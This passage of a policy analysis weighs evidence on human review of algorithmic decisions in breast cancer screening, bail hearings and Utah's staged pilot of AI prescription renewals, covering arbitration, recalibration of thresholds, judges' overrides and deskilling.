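The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but only part of it reflects fewer missed cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. About two-thirds of the improvement over standard reading comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, and the rest from the fall of 0.21 per 1,000 in interval cancers.

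Many of those extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness supports this view, but small tumours that have not spread are consistent with either explanation. Results from the next screening round would help, because fewer cancers should turn up then if AI found them earlier.

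### Using software to question a radiologist's decision

Germany's PRAIM study kept two radiologists for every scan and used the software to prompt them to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites, 260,739 of them with AI support. The software tagged the least suspicious scans, a little over half, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the scan normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

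In the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough for an alert, and radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 of them. They changed their minds about 1,077 of those scans, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the other 1,156 scans, for which they rejected the alert.

Radiologists had to form their own opinion before seeing the alert, which limits automation bias, but they saw the "normal" tag beforehand. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 seconds on the others. Some of that difference makes sense because tagged scans are usually easier, but some may reflect less careful checking.

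Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 2.5% lower, which could be due to chance.

These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a gap of only about 8%, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The researchers changed their analysis plan when they discovered the problem, and several checks supported the new method. Still, PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomised trial and has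 not yet reported interval cancers.

PRAIM also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Britain's GEMINI study used software to check the whole team's decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women screened in and around Aberdeen in 2023. Two people read each scan and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the software recommended one, two or three senior readers looked at the scan again with the suspicious areas marked.

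The senior readers reviewed 1,345 scans and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the reviews increased the number found by 10.4%. They also increased recalls by 11.3%. Arbitration had previously cleared four of the 11 women with cancer. The readers spent less than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated a workflow in which the software replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both classified a scan as normal. This reduced the number of human readings by up to 31%, assuming that only one senior reader reviews each scan flagged by the AI alone. The reduction falls to 25% with two senior readers and 19% with three.

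### The same software in different workflows

Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies covering about 1.03 million screening examinations. On average, AI changed neither the number of cancers found nor the number of recalls, but its effect on recalls varied greatly between studies.

Across five studies in which software sorted the scans, recalls fell by 11% on average (confidence interval 4% to 18%). The software decided how many people would read each scan in some studies, including MASAI, and cleared low-risk scans without any human reading in others. MASAI was the only one of the five that ran in a working clinic, and its early results had about 5% more recalls with AI. The average reduction therefore comes from the other four studies, which were simulations on old scans.

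Sossavi and colleagues report that recalls changed by between -20% and +90% when software replaced one of the two readers. The 20% fall is hard to reconcile with their data, in which the largest fall among the six studies of this type was about 7%. The 90% rise came from a German simulation in which either the radiologist or the software could trigger a recall and nobody arbitrated.

Differences between programs and countries could explain some of this variation, but a Turkish study in the same review compared three workflows using the same software on the same 18,421 examinations.

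| Workflow | Women recalled | Change in initial readings | Change in arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 6.34% | – | – |
| One radiologist and the software, either can recall | 6.12% | -50% | not reported |
| One radiologist and the software, a second radiologist rereads flagged scans | 5.91% | -23% | +32% |
| Software clears low-risk scans and recalls high-risk ones, one radiologist reads the rest | 4.48% | -70% | -29% |

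The researchers chose the software's threshold using the same scans they tested it on, so these results are probably too favourable. But this doesn't explain why the workflows differ so much. A hospital cannot predict from a program's accuracy alone how many women it will recall or how much work the program will save.

### What arbitration removes

Replacing a reader with software often creates more disagreements for people to settle. In two of the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, arbitrations roughly quadrupled. Researchers running simulations also have to guess what the arbitrators would decide, which can greatly affect the results. In the NHS study of Google's software, for example, Kelly and colleagues calculated that using the software as the second reader would increase cancer detection by about 18%, but that figure doesn't account for arbitration.

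Warren and colleagues then had people do the arbitration, using earlier scans of 45,602 women (after exclusions) from two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, judged 8,732 cases that needed a decision under the old arrangement or the new one. After arbitration, the software and one human reader found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two human readers. Sensitivity and specificity were non-inferior, but nearly all the expected gain in detection had disappeared.

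The loss was greatest among cancers diagnosed later. Before arbitration, the software or the human reader had flagged 32.4% of the women who later developed interval cancers, but after arbitration only 8.8% were still due for recall. With two human readers, the figure fell from 15.4% to 5.9%.

The arbitrators overruled the software's flags in 2,400 cases and were right in 2,307 of them (96%). In the other 93, the woman had cancer or later developed it. Accepting all 2,400 flags would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for every woman with cancer, whereas about one in five ordinary recalls in the study led to a cancer diagnosis.

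Warren and colleagues knew the tumour's location in 84 of the 93 missed cases. In 36 of these, the software had marked the wrong place, and in another 20 it had marked the right place but also others where there was no cancer. So further tests might have missed some of these cancers anyway.

Arbitrators also had earlier mammograms for three-quarters of the 93 women, and the software did not analyse these. A suspicious area that has not changed for years is usually harmless. In GEMINI, too, senior readers based 54% of their decisions not to recall on the lack of change since an earlier scan. Giving the software the earlier scans might therefore reduce false alarms more than training the arbitrators further would.

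The effect on workload depended on each centre's rules for arbitration. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre, which already arbitrated every proposed recall, they rose by 22%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. However, some centres let specially trained radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations, so the extra work may go to the staff who are hardest to find.

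### Resetting the threshold at live sites

Kelly and colleagues also tested Google's software on new patients at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The software read 9,266 mammograms, but its results did not affect anyone's care. Within about two weeks, it was clear that the software was flagging far too many women for recall. At one screening service it flagged 11.3% of women, while the first human reader flagged 3.8%. At the other it flagged 12.3%, while the first human reader flagged 5.3%.

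The software scores each scan and recommends a recall when the score is above a threshold. It still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts about as well as it had in the older data, scoring a randomly chosen breast with cancer higher than a randomly chosen healthy one about 98% of the time. But the researchers had set the threshold using scans from around 2016, and scores had shifted since then.

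One cause was new equipment. In the older data, the software flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer mammography machine, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on the same manufacturer's previous model. The human readers had also become more selective about whom they recalled, and the mix of patients had changed.

The researchers raised the threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. At the first service, the software's rate fell to 6.7%, which just met the target because the reader's rate was 4.7%. At the second, the software's rate fell only to 10%, and the reader's was also 4.7%. If the software had been in clinical use, the second service would have faced many unnecessary arbitrations even after the correction.

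A hospital therefore cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold or reuse an old one of its own. It should first test the software on current scans from its own machines, without letting the results affect patients' care, and repeat the test whenever the machines or the software change. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

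Such testing is hard to arrange. In GEMINI, the supplier recommended recalibrating the software before the study began, but the researchers had neither the time nor the approvals. Instead, they used thresholds from earlier local data and paused changes to the mammography machines. The software still flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the earlier data.

A quick check of recall rates also cannot reveal missed cancers. Kelly and colleagues had data on only 73 cancers after about two months. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, for each group of women being assessed. A single hospital could take years to gather enough cases for a small ethnic group or an uncommon type of machine. Siemens machines, for example, make up 16% of those in the NHS programme but supplied only 0.9%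 of the images used to train Google's software. Validation therefore needs both a local check of the threshold and pooled national data on whose cancers are missed.

### Should software clear low-risk scans alone?

The next possible step is letting the software clear the least suspicious scans without a radiologist looking at them. This would save the most work, and PRAIM's data strongly support it. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. At 39 seconds a reading and two readings a scan, that is about 170 hours of reading for each cancer found, compared with about two and a half hours for the other scans. Reading the tagged scans also led to 1,905 recalls, about 95 for each cancer.

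In terms of the escalation rule, the chance of error on a tagged scan is so low that radiologists would probably prevent more harm by spending those hours elsewhere. Eisemann and colleagues modelled leaving the tagged scans unread and found that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. But the figure of 20 cancers may be too low, because radiologists knew about the tag and read those scans quickly.

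A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, tested this kind of arrangement on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. The software cleared low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The scans also went through standard double reading, so women did not depend on the software alone. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and increased detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The detection rates cover only cancers found at screening, so they do not show how many cancers both strategies missed.

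One objection is that the software may miss particularly dangerous cancers. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) used Transpara alongside two radiologists to screen 15,356 women in Germany. Transpara missed 13 of the 115 cancers, including four of the 12 triple-negative ones, an aggressive type that lacks the three targets of many breast cancer drugs. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that human readers remain essential.

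Their results are less damaging to the proposal than this suggests, because they counted any score below 10 as a miss. Most of the missed cancers scored 9, and a sensible rule for clearing scans would still send those to a radiologist. But four scored 7 or less, and three of those were triple-negative. The numbers are too small to show that the software is worse than people at finding this type, but they are a good reason to check which cancers it misses as well as how many.

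Mistakes are also hard to detect. If no radiologist reads the cleared scans, most errors will emerge only as interval cancers or at the next screening, which may be three years away. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of cleared scans, but at PRAIM's rate of one cancer in about 7,700, even a sample of 10,000 would be expected to contain only one or two that radiologists could find. A programme could also withdraw review in stages, as Utah is doing with prescription renewals, but each stage would have to last long enough for interval cancers to appear.

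Automation also faces legal and practical obstacles. The NHS programme requires two human readers, and the Spanish researchers called for more work on legal and safety questions. Public support for AI in screening depends on human oversight, according to Sossavi and colleagues, and British mammogram readers favour replacing one reader with AI but reject full automation.

Programmes would also need enough radiologists to read the scans that software cannot process. Google's software excluded 8.7% of the women in the arbitration study, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images. In GEMINI, a fault in an old computer system meant that the AI never received the scans of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible. This did no harm because two people were reading every scan. A programme that had already cut its staff to match the reduced workload would have faced a backlog.

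### Will radiologists lose their skill?

All these arrangements depend on people who can tell when the software is wrong, and using it may gradually make them worse at this. The evidence so far comes mainly from other specialties. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* cites a study in which doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies (bowel examinations) became less likely to find growths called adenomas when they worked without it. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* notes that the question is still open in radiology. Staff at the Swedish hospital in that study trusted their AI application highly and were not very concerned that they could not see how it reached its results.

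If software cleared the low-risk scans, radiologists' skills could improve or decline. They would see far fewer normal mammograms but a higher proportion with cancer. In PRAIM's AI group, that proportion would have risen from about one in 155 to one in 64. Seeing cancers more often might help radiologists recognise them, but seeing fewer healthy breasts might make them recall too many women. MASAI cannot show how their skills would change, because it recruited women for only 20 months and its radiologists had trained under the old system.

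Training new readers may be the greater problem. The Aberdeen centre in GEMINI pairs inexperienced readers with experienced ones, and senior readers with at least five years' experience did its extra reviews. If software replaces the second reader, newcomers lose a colleague whose decisions they can compare with their own, while the need for experienced arbitrators grows. A programme could guard against this by still having two people read a random share of scans without AI. This would use up some of the time saved, but would train new readers and show whether experienced ones were losing their skill.

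## Bail hearings: what judges add when they overrule a risk score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision or drug treatment, require a deposit of money, or order detention. Many courts give the judge a risk score to help with this decision, which often takes only a few minutes. The score is usually only advice, so the judge can overrule it.

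Overrides are harder to evaluate in bail hearings than in breast screening, where a missed cancer usually comes to light within a few years. If a judge jails someone who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

Bail scores predict pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Most of the tools are simple checklists. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, adds up points for nine factors covering the defendant's age and criminal history.

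Bail risk tools are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six tools, which scored a defendant who went on to commit misconduct higher than one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time and a perfect tool 100%, so a judge with useful extra information could improve on the prediction. Recorded misconduct is also a rough measure of behaviour, because arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

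Once a tool has scored defendants, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Kentucky's tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and in 2011 the state began recommending release without money bail for everyone below 14. This covered about 90% of defendants, although judges had previously granted such release in only 32% of cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that with the same scores, a cut-off of 4 points would have matched the judges' earlier practice.

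A judge who overrides a recommendation may disagree with the prediction, or accept the prediction but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A fair test of judges' skill has to separate these two reasons.

### The missing outcomes

Researchers also have to deal with selective labels, meaning that they see outcomes only for some decisions. They can find out what released defendants did, but not what detained defendants would have done.

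Suppose that 100 defendants have the same risk score, and an algorithm would release all of them. Judge A releases 60, of whom 12 (20%) commit misconduct. The algorithm's misconduct rate would also be 20% only if the other 40 would have committed misconduct at the same rate. But Judge A may have jailed those 40 for good reasons that the score leaves out, such as threats to a witness. Judge A's records don't show what they would have done if released, so the algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 12% (if none would have committed misconduct) to 52% (if all would have).

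A second judge helps if the court assigns cases roughly at random, because both judges then receive similar defendants. Judge B is more lenient and releases 80.

| | Released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 of 100 | 12 (20%) |
| Judge B | 80 of 100 | 20 (25%) |
| Everyone released (estimate) | 100 of 100 | 30 (30%) |

The misconduct rate rises by 5 percentage points when the release rate rises by 20 points, so a straight line through the two judges' rates gives a misconduct rate of 30% if everyone were released. This is the estimate for the algorithm. It also implies that Judge A chose fairly well, because 18 of the 40 jailed defendants (45%) would have committed misconduct. If Judge B's misconduct rate had been 20%, the same as Judge A's, the line would have been flat, and Judge A could have done equally well by choosing whom to jail at random.

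The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the data. This assumption is safer when some judges release nearly everyone with a given score, because the line then extends only a short way past the data.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method in a large mid-Atlantic city. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020, when the city suspended the tool because the pandemic had stopped the interviews it relied on. The court used a rota for assignments, so judges working at the same times received similar cases.

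The tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. Because recommendations to release were much more common, slightly more than half of all overrides were harsher than the recommendation.

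The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who predicts it better than the algorithm should see less of it among the people they release. To avoid penalising leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores. They estimated what those people would have done by extrapolating across judges, as in the example above, and repeated this for a range of cut-offs.

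Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and they report the same figures in the later version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The result supports Ben Green's criticism that oversight policies rely on people to correct algorithms without evidence that people can do so.

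The judges jailed 17% of defendants, and 15.9% of those they released committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct, so the judges as a group showed no sign of jailing the riskier defendants. Releasing everyone would still have increased the number of cases of misconduct, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

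The standard error on the 69% is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The better 10% is about six judges, and with a standard error of 6 points, the data do not firmly rule out that there were none. Still, judges do seem to differ in skill, because their performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance).

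The main result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. It also held when they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. By that measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The city's checklist was not an especially high standard for judges to meet. A machine-learning model using the same data lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than that model.

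### What the better judges did differently

To look for explanations, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The better group included all judges with less than a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so the group was larger than the 10% of judges who probably beat the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. They differed in how they used facts that the score left out. The judges had a written report on each defendant that included details of the charge and notes from a pretrial officer. Judges in the worse group were more inclined to jail people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more inclined to release people who were charged with violence against an adult, or for whom the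 officer had noted an aggravating factor, usually a threat to others, even though both facts did predict misconduct.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the data available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their group, which suggests that their extra information was useful. The worse judges did worse than the model of their group, so they would have made better decisions by applying their usual habits consistently.

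Some of the inconsistency came from judges reacting to recent cases. After a judge heard a case in which a defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The decline came from the worse group of judges, and misconduct among the people they released hardly changed.

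The better judges also imposed different conditions. For defendants with similar scores, they were about 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, these judges may have done well partly by predicting defendants' behaviour better and partly by changing it, which a tool that only recommends release or detention cannot do.

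A court could not easily have picked out the better judges in advance, because experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not predict performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but former prosecutors did no worse than others. Inquest describes an analysis of nearly 70,000 New York City cases in which judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention and set cash bail about 32% higher. Those figures show that these judges were harsher, but don't measure how well they predicted misconduct.

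### Large gains in simulations, small ones in court

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the best-known estimate of what an algorithm could achieve. They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City and used differences in leniency between judges to deal with the missing outcomes for jailed defendants. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released then missed court. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest.

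In the simulation, releasing people in order of predicted risk reduced misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. This misconduct, labelled "crime" in the study, was mostly missed court dates. The algorithm also made every decision in the simulation, which is very different from advising a judge who can ignore it.

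Real courts have seen much smaller effects. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia meant to keep low-risk offenders out of jail had little or no effect on incarceration. Judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

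However, judges do respond to recommendations, even when the prediction behind them is not new. Kentucky's judges could already ask for a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the state added its recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants without changing how it calculated risk. Albright used about 131,000 cases to compare these defendants with high-risk ones, who received no recommendation, before and after the change. Release without money bail rose by about 50% for the low- and moderate-risk groups. Part of this rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. Excluding that, the increase was 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

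Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so the judge learned nothing new about them from the score. Their chance of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the state if the defendant offends. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not measure blame directly.

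This is compatible with the small effect on incarceration, because some defendants who no longer needed to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

### A trial in which the judge did better

The main evidence against replacing judges comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. In a random half, the judge saw the PSA scores and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise. Random assignment avoids the selective labels problem in a different way, because both halves should contain the same share of people who would commit misconduct if released. Researchers can therefore compare the judge's mistakes in each half without knowing that share.

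Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70% of cases to 75%, but did not reduce mistakes. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more mistakes than the judge made without it. Most of the extra mistakes would have been requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

This result may not contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies compare different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation at the cut-off that Dane County had chosen. That cut-off was strict, with the tool recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge working without it required cash bail in 25%. Only about 5% of cases led to an arrest for violence. If that is roughly the share of people who would have been violent on release,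 requiring cash bail in 36% of cases is a mistake in at least 31% of all cases, however well the tool ranks people. Much of the tool's poor result therefore probably comes from its cut-off rather than its predictions. The Wisconsin judge may also have been unusually good, like the better minority of judges in the other city.

### Should judges lose their discretion?

On accuracy alone, the data from the mid-Atlantic city support ending overrides altogether. The misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's in the worse group of judges and 1.5 points below it in the better group. The overall average was 2.4 points above the algorithm's, which implies that the better group heard roughly a fifth of the cases. Letting the algorithm make every decision would therefore lower misconduct by 2.4 points, while taking discretion away from only the worse group would lower it by about 2.7. Letting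 the better judges keep their discretion would add only about 0.3 points to the reduction, and a court would struggle to identify those judges.

However, the same judge may be right to override a score because of a threat to a witness and wrong to override one because of a missing phone number, so restricting certain kinds of override may be more useful than restricting certain judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Rambachan's work on the data that Kleinberg and colleagues used. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions with the algorithm's where the errors occurred improved results under a wide range of views about the harms of crime and detention. When the algorithm replaced every decision, whether results improved depended on which view one took.

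Judges have fewer things to weigh in bail decisions than in sentencing, where they must also consider punishment and deterrence. The objection that a score predicts one outcome while a judge has to weigh several is therefore weaker for bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges were legally required to consider only misconduct, and they predicted it poorly under every definition the researchers tried.

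A risk score can rank defendants, but it can't determine how many of them to jail, and that number matters more than the ranking. Angelova and colleagues estimate that using the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, which they value at $58 million in earnings and government benefits. These amounts depend on debatable estimates of the cost of crime and detention, but the second is about twenty times the first. Someone accountable to the public should openly decide how many people to jail, whether or not judges can still depart from that decision.

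Detention also takes away the liberty of someone who has not been convicted, so the defendant should be able to learn the reasons and dispute them. A defendant can show that a missed court date in the record belongs to someone else, or deny having threatened a witness. It is much harder to dispute a claim that people with similar records often miss court. It is harder still when the claim comes from a proprietary tool such as COMPAS, whose maker publishes little about how it works.

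Defendants may not get a proper chance to respond even when a judge makes the decision. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing began. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, and defendants appeared by video link from jail. The judge typically asked them nothing, and public defenders offered only perfunctory information. Defendants there would have lost little opportunity to contest their detention if the algorithm had made the decision.

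### Ways to restrict overrides

Courts can restrict overrides without abolishing them, but researchers have tested few of the options.

Kentucky required judges to give a reason for overriding the state's recommendation, but a few spoken words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. The recommendation still changed many decisions. Because the state introduced the recommendation and this requirement together, Albright's results do not show what a stricter requirement would add, or whether it would make the remaining overrides more accurate. Full written reasons would at least give the defendant something to answer and let the court check later which reasons predicted misconduct.

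Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of people who committed misconduct after release. They did not test this, and the evidence that it would help comes from laboratory studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in one study, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm when they learned after each case whether they were right. People did considerably worse in studies without this feedback.

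A judge cannot get the same quality of feedback. Nobody can tell a judge that a detention was unnecessary, so news about individual cases will mostly be about releases that went wrong. The worse judges already overreact to such news. Feedback would also have to cover people who behaved well, because a judge who learns only that many of those who missed court had no phone cannot tell whether having no phone matters.

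Comparing each judge's overall results with the algorithm's would avoid some of these problems, but the sample for each judge is small. On average, each of the 62 judges heard about 610 cases in three and a half years and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone could move a judge's rate by about 3 points in either direction, which is more than the average effect of overrides.

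Public pressure on judges is not a substitute for feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

A court could let judges overrule the score only for listed facts that predict misconduct and are missing from the score. The comparison between better and worse judges suggests including facts such as an officer's evidence of a threat and leaving out facts such as an address in another state. No court in these studies has tested such a list. Kahneman's account of the US sentencing guidelines suggests that binding rules can reduce noise, but it doesn't suggest that they make predictions more accurate.

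The list would also need grounds for leniency. Pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city could recommend an override in specific situations if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, and nearly all of these recommendations were to detain. If a fact is easy to record and reliably predicts misconduct, adding it to the score would be simpler than asking each judge to remember it.

Approve-only authority, which lets a rule release people but not detain them, has better evidence than the other options. Kentucky ran a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme reduced the total time arrestees spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and new arrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in new arrests could be due to chance. The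 programme removed judges' power to make harsh overrides in the cases where detention is hardest to justify. The estimates apply only to low-level arrests, so they don't show what would happen if a state extended automatic release to more serious charges.

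## Prescription renewals in Utah: reducing doctors' review in stages

Kentucky's rule released people automatically, but only after low-level arrests. Utah has put similar limits on software that renews prescriptions, and is also introducing it in stages. Doctors check every decision at first and fewer later. Much therefore depends on the validation standard, the evidence the state requires before each step.

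Americans who take a medicine for years need a prescriber to renew the prescription periodically. Doctors often do this without talking to the patient, but the requests take time, and some patients run out of medicine while they wait. In January 2026 Doctronic, a company with an online AI health assistant, began handling renewals in Utah. State rules normally leave this decision to licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can set rules aside temporarily so that a company can test a product under supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, expresses the hope that patients will take their medicines more reliably, avoid some hospital visits and cost the health system less.

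### What the software may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". For 12 months, the software may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new medicine or change a dose. It may renew only the 192 drugs on an attached list, which includes vitamins, antacids, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners but no controlled substances. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

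A patient proves their identity through an outside service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it escalates the request to a doctor. Otherwise it asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the request.

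The software must escalate if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient may be having a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. But if the software cannot verify the patient or the prescription, the agreement provides only an email address for technical support, which is a weak fallback for a patient about to run out of tablets.

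In the later stages, this comes close to approve-only authority, which some laws now impose on health insurers. Approve-only authority suits insurers better, because an insurer that wrongly approves a treatment mostly loses money, whereas a wrongly renewed medicine can injure the patient. Delaying a renewal can also be dangerous, because a patient who suddenly stops taking a blood thinner may have a stroke. The harm from each kind of error differs from drug to drug, so a single escalation threshold for all 192 would be hard to justify.

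### Three stages and no pass mark

The agreement reduces doctors' review as follows:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | How often the software approves requests, how often doctors agree, and how often renewals reach the pharmacy without technical problems |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
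| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

In the first stage, the doctor prevails in any disagreement because no renewal goes to the pharmacy without their approval. From the second stage on, a doctor who spots a mistake may have to contact a patient who is already taking the medicine.

Public accounts of the stages have differed. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and a state spokesperson told MedPage Today (2026) the same in April. The signed agreement specified 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since amended it to require 250 prescriptions in each medication group. For the second stage, Fierce Healthcare's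 *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review all of them.

Doctronic's agreement sets no required figure for any of the measures it calls "benchmarks." The state says companies advance only after meeting the benchmarks in their agreements, so officials have to decide what is good enough for Doctronic after they have seen its results.

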